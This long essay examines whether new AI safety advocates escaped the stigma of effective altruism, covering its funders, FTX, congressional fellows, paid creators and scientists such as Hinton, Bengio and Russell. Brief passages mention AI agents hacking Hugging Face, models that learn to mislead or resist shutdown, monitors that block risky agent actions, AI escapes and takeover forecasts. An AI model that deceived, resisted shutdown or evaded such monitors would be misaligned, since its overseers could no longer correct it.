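# New messengers for AI safety beyond effective altruism

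## How effective altruism became a liability for AI safety

AI safety is research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, above all catastrophic harm (mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control). The field took much of its early money and many of its people from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. After 2022 EA's reputation fell, and the connection made it harder to get AI safety a hearing. Since then scientists, youth groups, bereaved parents, national-security figures, populist conservatives and state officials have taken up AI regulation. A common claim is that these new messengers freed AI safety from the stigma of its association with EA.

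People who make the claim often cite a US Senate vote in July 2025 on preemption, meaning federal law or action that overrides state law. The proposal, known as the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. How much credit the new messengers deserve depends partly on how strong the stigma around effective altruism was to begin with, and among whom.

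### From malaria to machine intelligence

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) recounts that the movement's early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. The movement spread during the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities.

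The route from there to AI runs through the same arithmetic. Suppose that mosquito nets save one life for every $5,000 or so. Suppose also that extinction would prevent a trillion future people from ever living, and that some research program would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation the program saves a million lives, so it beats the nets at any price below $5 billion. "Longtermists", the effective altruists who make protecting future generations a top priority, find this kind of reasoning compelling. Its weak point is the one in a million, which nobody knows how to measure. (Someone who expects dangerous AI within a couple of decades doesn't need the trillion at all, since the eight billion people now alive are reason enough.)

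AI safety is older than effective altruism. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of the field and its donors, begins with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and its staff shifted their focus to its dangers in 2005. The other early center was Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both groups thought that making a superhuman AI safe would be extremely hard and expected AI progress to accelerate sharply at some point.

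MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) lists early research on AI's long-term impact among the sources of effective altruism, along with applied ethics and evidence-based giving. But according to Campos and Schiff, people from the movement only became the leading actors in AI safety in 2015 and 2016. They were less pessimistic about the technical problem, expected AI to improve gradually, and wanted influence inside AI companies and governments. Campos and Schiff single out the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and Karnofsky ran the foundation that funded much of the rest of the field.

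### One large funder

That foundation was Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky started its AI program in 2016, and by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, the program had granted the field $330 million. The money paid for training for young researchers, conferences, academic work and several new organizations.

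Those sums are small compared with Coefficient Giving's recent commitments. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the movement's online forum, estimates from public grants that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and that the next-largest source, Longview Philanthropy, moved $60 million.

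Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is an example of what the money supports. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked the developer hub Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Coefficient helped Redwood get its start and still funds it, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

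The funder still supports the poor. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to global health programs from 2026 through 2028, including $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient therefore expects to spend roughly as much on global health as on AI safety in 2026.

The money also no longer comes from one couple alone. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. But *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that its total giving across all causes passed $1 billion that year, so most of the money still comes from the couple. Because funding was so concentrated, a critic could often tie an AI safety organization to effective altruism by looking up a single grant.

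### FTX, the congressional fellows and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor and had set out to get rich to give the money away. In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had let a trading firm he also owned use their money. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had made AI safety one of its priorities, and its staff resigned within days of the collapse.

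The fraud gave outsiders a reason to doubt the judgment of people who had presented Bankman-Fried as a model, though it had no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. It also tied the movement's name to a widely known scandal. In August 2026, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) still described the movement as recovering from FTX.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* did further damage by describing how Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of people working on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows in government, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022, used it. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of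 fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from a job at OpenAI.

The fellows were a small part of the spending. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank known as CSET, had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants. The RAND Corporation had received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 alone, about a third of it for research on risks from advanced AI. In April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, had circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. (RAND said that the document was not yet final.)

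Open Philanthropy's close ties to the companies that Congress was considering regulating turned this from a story about philanthropy into one about conflicts of interest. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of an intermediary suggested an attempt to hide where the money came from.

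Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded that the program pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Politico, however, had found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that described the program as open to applicants who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said that no particular worldview was expected. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that the OpenAI grant had been for safety work and had bought no equity. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organizations also fund congressional fellows.

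I think the article's evidence supports a narrower claim than its headline. The article shows who paid whom, and that the arrangement was easy to miss from outside. It does not identify a provision of any bill that a fellow changed on a funder's behalf. Still, advocates are already on the defensive if they have to explain that the money came with no instructions.

A month later, on November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the staff threatened to quit, and within five days Altman was back and most of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. Two of the four had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a British effective-altruist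 charity.

Many people in the technology industry concluded, on thin evidence, that believers in AI doom had tried to wreck a successful company. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and found that concerns about product safety had not driven it. By then the other explanation had circulated for four months. The episode led investors and engineers who had shrugged off FTX to see effective altruism as a threat to their own work.

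### Who minded, and what they minded

An "EA stigma" is a loss of credibility with a particular audience because of a link to effective altruism. Most of the American public cannot have directly held this stigma, because few people knew the term. Scribner's headline still called it an "obscure philosophy" in September 2026, nearly four years after FTX. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI safety, on how people outside the two main centers of the debate respond: "Who are you guys?" Dropping the EA label would not make the movement more familiar to them.

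People in Silicon Valley and Washington did know the term "effective altruism" and had opinions about it. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the Massachusetts senator who wants to break up big technology companies. On the left in Washington, the official said, "they think EAs are the devil." Each group thus associated the movement with its own opponents. This is one anonymous person's impression, reported second-hand, and Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, which has argued that AI safety needs a broader base. But the remark fits what critics on each side have written.

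Critics on the left complain that effective altruists distract from harms AI already causes and are too close to the companies causing them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, since few other firms could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those rich companies and spare smaller ones. Some people in AI safety also worry about the movement's closeness to AI companies. Transformer cites the researcher Daniel Filan, who compared the situation to people worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) goes much further, arguing that Silicon Valley's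 elite took up the movement because it supplied a justification for oligarchy.

Critics on the right see effective altruists as a godless, left-leaning elite that wants to tell everyone else what to do. In *Effective altruism*, an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, Carroll (2026) calls the movement "the atheist religion of the global tech elite". The movement's demographics make it easy to caricature, since 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32. The Trump administration, which has attacked the movement by name, also argues that slowing AI down would hand China the lead.

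These complaints differ too much for a single change of spokesperson to answer them all. Raji objected that effective altruists would help the leading AI companies, while the administration objects that they would hobble those companies. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot can answer the charge that AI's dangers are science fiction, but has no special standing on the race with China. A retired general has that standing, but may do nothing to reassure someone who thinks the whole debate serves powerful institutions.

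## The case for new messengers, and what counts as independence

A messenger is the person or group an audience sees making a claim, rather than whoever pays for or drafts it. The argument that new messengers freed AI safety from its link to effective altruism has four premises, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Association with effective altruism costs AI safety influence with some audiences.* The best evidence would be an audience that likes a proposal less once it learns of the link. Hostile articles are weaker evidence, because some of their writers would oppose AI regulation whoever proposed it. The premise fails for any audience that has never heard of effective altruism.
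2. *The new advocates are free of the association.* Records of grants, jobs and joint planning bear on this. So do the audience's beliefs, since a senator can't hold a grant against an advocate without knowing about it.
3. *Their advocacy changed outcomes.* A lawmaker who switched sides after meeting them would be good evidence, as would a bill that adopted their wording. The premise fails if the votes were already there, for instance because senators dislike federal preemption on any subject.
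4. *Those outcomes served AI safety's aims.* A law that made developers test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities would qualify. A law on chatbots for children might protect children and leave the risk of catastrophe where it was.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

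New messengers can also succeed for reasons unrelated to stigma. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid for on someone else's channel drew 1.6 million. ControlAI paid to reach people who had probably never come across its own channel. It seems unlikely that they had been avoiding it because of effective altruism.

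### How a stigma spreads

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "courtesy stigma" for discredit that passes to people who did nothing to earn it. The daughter of a convict or the wife of a psychiatric patient shares some of the disgrace because other people treat her and her relative in some respects as one. Goffman thought the effect weakened with each step away from the stigmatized person.

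Caroline Ellison ran the trading firm that spent FTX customers' money, and pleaded guilty to fraud. In 2026 Manifund, a platform that raises money for effective-altruist and AI safety projects, hired her as an administrator, amid what Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes as considerable uproar. Manifund also backs the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco program that trains online creators to talk about AI safety. A TikTok creator who trained there is three steps removed from Ellison. On Goffman's account, little of her discredit should reach the creator, but a hostile writer can make the connection seem closer by naming them both in the same sentence.

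How a messenger's bad reputation affects a message depends on what it makes listeners doubt. In 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and varied only the named source. The articles changed more minds when the students trusted the source, although the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Later research separates doubts about whether a source knows the subject from doubts about whether it has a reason to mislead. Someone who argues against their own interest overcomes the second doubt. In an experiment that Elaine Walster and colleagues published in 1966, a convicted criminal who called for stronger prosecutors was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor.

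FTX made effective altruism's judgment look poor, and the story of the congressional fellows made its motives look suspect. In a survey cited by Transformer, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the field's stated motives, because acting on them often looks the same as seeking power. An eminent scientist can answer doubts about expertise, and a bereaved parent with no stake in the industry can answer doubts about motive.

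A new messenger can offset the stigma of an association by disclosing it and winning the audience over anyway, through expertise or an obvious lack of self-interest. The messenger can also avoid the stigma by having no such link or by cutting an existing one. A fellowship for AI writers at the magazine Asterisk took a step in this direction. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the magazine's programs, and in a funding request on Manifund the organizers said they also wanted other donors, so that neither they nor their fellows would be too closely associated with one organization.

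A messenger who hides a stigma keeps the stigmatized link but doesn't disclose it. Until someone finds out, this works as well as avoiding the stigma, and perhaps better, since the messenger keeps the funding. After that, the audience has reason to doubt the messenger's motives because of the concealment as well as the link.

### Five kinds of tie

A tie to effective altruism can run through money, people, ideas, coordination or self-identification.

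Funding is the easiest tie to trace, but funding for AI safety does not always come from effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, got most of its money from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. A creator with an FLI grant therefore has a strong financial tie to AI safety but a looser one to effective altruism.

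Personal ties come from shared staff, boards, friendships and marriages. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes moving from the movement's largest funder to a leading AI company to help design the character of its model Claude.

A tie through ideas means sharing the movement's reasoning, such as the longtermist case for putting future generations first. Fear of an AI catastrophe does not by itself count as such a tie, since Yudkowsky's institute was worried about one years before effective altruism existed.

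Coordination means planning together, through shared scripts, timing or draft bills. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges that a network of political committees, funders and nonprofits set out to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. A shared funder doesn't by itself establish coordination, because groups with the same donor may never speak to each other. Groups can also coordinate without sharing a donor.

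People can drop the effective altruist label more easily than their other ties to the movement. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's online forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Some may have changed their minds, but someone can drop the label and keep the same funders, colleagues and beliefs.

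A messenger can take money from an AI safety group without sharing its central belief. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science educators, took ControlAI's money for an episode of his channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. A volunteer who read the longtermists in college and was never paid has an intellectual tie but no financial one.

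An advocate can also have ties that the audience doesn't know about, so asking whether an advocate is independent involves two questions. One is whether the audience knows about or suspects any ties, since those are the ones that matter for stigma. The other is whether the advocate would say the same thing without the ties, which concerns the independence of their own judgment.

### Creators paid with AI safety money

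Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started Frame to build "reach and trust beyond the AI safety and EA bubble", as Singh put it in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The eight-week program, held in early 2026, took 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. By Singh's count, they made over 260 pieces of content, with an estimated 7 million views.

The program's funders are hard to identify. *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing on effective altruism's opportunities board, promised flights, housing, meals and a stipend, and included increased engagement with effective altruism among the program's benefits. One successful applicant nevertheless asked donors on Manifund to cover travel and living costs. That appeal names Manifund, Mox and Explainable as the program's presenters, but all three are tied to one funding platform and the two founders. Manifund, which Chen co-founded,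 runs Mox, a San Francisco workspace, and Explainable is Singh's own project. Singh calls the funding "generous" but doesn't name the donors.

Frame's formal control over content was loose. It required 60% of a fellow's output during the program to deal with AI's impact on society, but fellows could choose any topic within that, from automation at work to human extinction, and reach their own conclusions. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, posts mainly about AI and jobs.

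Selection and the hope of further work probably have more influence than the rule does. According to *Meet the Fellows*, Frame looked for "past AI safety engagement", among other things, when choosing its second group. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, which funds creators directly, looks for people with a following who already want to raise awareness of AI risk. Programs like these mostly amplify people who already agree, so the money need not have changed their beliefs. But 60% of Frame's first fellows later got funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and similar groups, and a creator who hopes for the next contract has a reason not to annoy those groups.

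Some members of the second group, 14 people who trained from September to November 2026, had much closer ties. One worked with the Center for AI Safety to turn safety research into popular content. Another worked on recruitment for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and a third joined Humans in Control to help build "a grassroots movement of parents, workers, veterans". Singh had offered safety organizations an "Amplifier" track, in which fellows would promote the organization's message. Fellows in that position do communications work for the organization, even if they look independent on screen. Others ran their own channels and kept more freedom.

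Sponsors vary in how much they disclose. ControlAI's deal with SciShow was an ordinary sponsorship. At the other extreme, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a lot of money to warn that AI would kill everyone. 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the firm would not name its client and had already scripted the video, including which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She turned the offer down. Because the client is unknown, her account isn't evidence against any particular AI safety group.

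The industry's side also pays creators. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that companies or groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote largely pro-industry articles, mostly without disclosure. (Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, an AI watchdog that worked with a fellow from Frame's second group.) US rules on influencer advertising cover commercial endorsements but do not clearly apply to paid opinions on policy, so creators often decide for themselves whether to disclose.

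Prices are low enough that both sides can keep paying creators. In another Manifund request, Singh proposed spending $55,000 on about 275 videos by 100 creators, or $200 a video, and expected 11 to 14 million views. The industry-backed group Build American AI pays $5,000 per post, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

Frame is not astroturf, meaning a campaign that presents itself as grassroots while hiding its organizers or funders. Its founders publicly name their partners on effective altruism's own forum, though few people who watch a fellow's video will read that forum. The fellows escape the stigma mainly because their viewers don't know about the tie and most wouldn't recognize the movement's name. A line on screen saying who paid would settle whether Frame is hiding its funders, and it would probably do very little harm to the fellows' credibility with those viewers.

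### Too close to the companies?

The other argument for independence concerns conflicts of interest. Connor Williams (2026) published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* on November 19, the day Anthropic went public. Williams also thinks effective altruists are too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants "humanists" to take the lead. The argument about conflicts of interest would hold even if everyone admired effective altruism. It also makes hidden ties more important, because a grant that no viewer has heard of can't damage a creator's credibility but can still make the creator reluctant to demand something that would hurt the donor.

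*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, sets out the financial side of the case. Effective altruists made AI safety a top cause, and some went to work at AI companies. The companies became enormously valuable and the staff became rich. They now give money through channels the movement built, and some of it reaches organizations that evaluate and oversee those same companies.

Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, estimated that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could have well over $100 billion for philanthropy if both companies went public at valuations above their latest ones. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that most of the donations from Anthropic will go to "inoffensive safety research" of the kind companies already do.

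This amounts to a failure of restraint only if the money or the friendships also soften what people ask for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticized its safety practices, thinks this is a real risk. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would badly hurt those companies.

Williams's complaint about handing the future to AI is separate because it concerns values. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) makes a related charge against utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. A person could hold or reject that view whether or not they had a financial stake in an AI company. Both essays appeared in *AI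 Frontiers*, which is published by the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks runs the center, which has taken money from Open Philanthropy and would be an obvious candidate to lead if effective altruists stepped back.

The best reply starts with the fact that these beliefs came before the money. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the company leaders who now warn of extinction gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, even though they had a great deal to lose.

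Alexander was answering a cruder accusation, that the warnings are a ploy to raise share prices or shut out competitors. His evidence is strong against that accusation but weaker against Williams's argument, because a person can sincerely fear extinction and still favor remedies that let a friend's company survive. The employees' statement is better evidence, since the signatories asked for something that could cost them money. But it is easier to sign a general call to slow down than to support a bill that would stop a particular training run.

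*Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a forum post about the split between people who accept voluntary commitments and people who want binding standards, warns against assuming that company money predicts which camp a person belongs to. Its example is someone at a leading company who had not changed his mind to suit his employer. He would have signed a 2025 statement on superintelligence if he had not feared that doing so would hurt his career.

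A fair test would compare what advocates with and without money from AI companies say about the same binding measure, such as a license that a regulator could refuse. Even then, a donor who prefers mild rules may believe that a careful company at the frontier is better than a careless one, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that belief from self-interest. Conflict-of-interest rules exist for cases like this. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its lawsuit without anyone having to prove the judge is dishonest. By that standard, a new spokesperson whose salary comes from donated Anthropic stock has the same conflict as the old one.

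## Scientists and national-security figures

Many of the people who understand AI best have worked for AI companies or taken grants from AI safety donors, so a conflict-of-interest rule as strict as the one for judges would disqualify them. Scientists and national-security figures ask to be heard anyway because of their expertise. Some of them have almost no connection to effective altruism, while others have been connected to it for a decade.

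### Three professors and their donors

Geoffrey Hinton, who warns about AI's dangers, had strong reasons to defend the technology. He did much of the early work on neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's models, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for it. Google bought his company in 2013 and employed him for ten years. He left in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google.

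His alarm began with a technical argument. For decades he had treated digital neural networks as a crude copy of the brain. By early 2023 he suspected they were the better design, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then pool what they learn, while people have to teach each other by talking. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He now thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

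Hinton wants to slow AI down and put it under international supervision. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an open letter of October 13, 2026, in which Hinton and about 400 other scientists asked for a global body to write rules for containing models that can hack and to record every escape.

Effective altruists are not known to have funded Hinton, but he is linked to them through people and events. He shared the Toronto stage with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers Campos and Schiff single out in their account of the movement's takeover of AI safety. In 2024, when the US government's standards agency was about to appoint Christiano to its AI safety institute, VentureBeat reported that some staff were threatening to resign over his ties to effective altruism. Field introduces him as a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent a standard way of training chatbots,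 and doesn't mention the movement. Christiano told the Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, a more alarming forecast than most effective altruists were making when Washington turned against them.

Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports Bengio's account of changing his mind after the release of ChatGPT. Bengio says he had for years avoided thoughts that threatened his view of himself as someone doing good, but then began to wonder whether his children would have a future.

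In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls "Scientist AI". Most companies train models to pursue objectives, and a model with an objective can learn to mislead people or resist being shut down. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only make honest predictions about the world. Engineers could use it to check other systems, for instance by having it estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. By January 2026 this work had made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin". In November he was still telling CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers". He thinks a fix exists but doubts that companies under competitive pressure will wait for it.

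LawZero's funding makes it hard to classify Bengio as a messenger from outside effective altruism. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) named its first donors as the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Of these, Open Philanthropy has the strongest ties to effective altruism, and Tallinn has long supported AI safety groups close to the movement. LawZero reported in August 2025 that a Gates Foundation grant had brought the total raised to more than US$35 million. A year later, Canada and Germany promised "up to" C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026), though Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, treats the full sum as secured. The full amount would be about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025.

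Effective-altruist money helped LawZero start but would be a small part of its future funding. The governments have their own interests. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised the project for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero had said at its launch that its nonprofit status would insulate it from market and government pressure.

Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) records $2.4 million for safety research at the institute Bengio founded, including $1.6 million for him and his co-investigators. The grant came more than five years before he raised the alarm, which makes it less likely that the money prompted his warning, though it may have put him among colleagues who took the danger seriously. His present views differ somewhat from those of his donors' circle, since he admits that few others who worry about catastrophe share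 his optimism. LawZero also recruited from outside that circle. Its board chair, Maria Eitel, founded the Nike Foundation, and LawZero's announcement lists a former Rolls-Royce chief executive as a director and a former Swedish prime minister as an adviser.

Stuart Russell has the strongest financial tie to effective altruism of the three, although he was also the first to warn about AI. He is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard AI textbook, whose first edition in 1995 raised the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2014 he co-wrote a newspaper article warning about superintelligence with the physicist Stephen Hawking and others. He spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2015, and a year later Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy said he was more focused on the risks it cared about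 than any comparably senior academic it knew of, and called him "an effective communicator with a good reputation". Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* lists a further $12 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote his book *Human Compatible*.

As with the creators Frame selected, the funder picked someone who already agreed with it and paid to help them reach more people. Russell's main demand is that developers be required to show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies are. In October 2025 he, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely and with public support.

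None of the three describes himself as an effective altruist, and none relies on longtermist calculations about the value of future lives. Hinton thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent risk of AI killing everyone within decades, and points out that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

### Who wrote the sentence on extinction

On May 30, 2023, four weeks after Hinton left Google, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and academics in fields from philosophy to climate science. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign (IT Brew, 2023).

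The center had recently taken large sums from effective-altruist funders. The foundation Good Ventures supplied $10.6 million in the seven months before the statement. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records $5.2 million of this in November 2022. Good Ventures lists another $1.4 million in February 2023, for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, and a second Good Ventures notice adds $4 million in April. FTX had also given the center $6.5 million in 2022, which the bankrupt exchange's new managers later investigated.

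Hinton, Bengio and Russell would have warned about AI even if the Center for AI Safety had never existed, which weakens any criticism of the statement as an effective-altruist production with famous names attached. Hinton had publicly announced his views before the statement appeared, and Bengio and Russell had signed a Future of Life Institute letter in March that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

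The center's contribution was bringing the signatories together. Hinton and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on very little about what to do, and a text that mentioned licenses or pauses would have lost some of the signatories. A lawyer usually drafts an affidavit, and courts accept it if the witness who swears to it believes the words and can defend them under questioning. By that standard, the scientists' endorsement was independent, even though the center, which has strong ties to effective altruism, chose the wording and timing and decided to leave out any policy.

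The Center for AI Safety also couldn't control which messenger the public noticed. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) began "Top AI Scientists Warn", but Roose's New York Times article, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), attributed the warning to the companies. Readers who learned of the statement that way had a reason to suspect a corporate ploy, and the scientists' independence did little to reassure them.

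In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the center a $1.9 million "exit grant" meant to fund it for about a year. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, then began working with different partners and using different language.

### From restraint to advantage over China

In March 2025 Hendrycks published a paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security and co-founded Schmidt Sciences, one of LawZero's first donors. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies and the Pentagon.

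In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) borrow their main idea from nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate all the others, its rivals could not safely let it succeed, so they would sabotage the project, first by hacking it and then, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. Since every government can foresee this, none should try. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and military.

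The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an unmistakable attack. Here a government would have to strike first, based on a guess about how close a rival's software was to a threshold that no one has defined, and a wrong guess could start a war. Still, the paper's position is less hawkish than its language, because the threat of sabotage also applies to the United States. If the United States began a crash program to reach superintelligence first, the authors would expect China to attack it.

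Many people who argue from national security drop that restraint at home. A person who fears AI itself and a person who fears China can start from the same fact, such as that a model could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. The first sees the danger in the system, so every developer should test and contain the model, and should not build it if neither is possible. The second is worried about who controls the system, so what matters is which country gets it first. Caution at an American company then becomes a disadvantage, since each month it loses is a month that China gains. The obvious next step is to call for denying China the chips it needs and protecting American models from theft. Someone who set out to make AI less dangerous can then end up supporting more electricity, more government contracts and fewer rules for American companies, which would bring more AI sooner.

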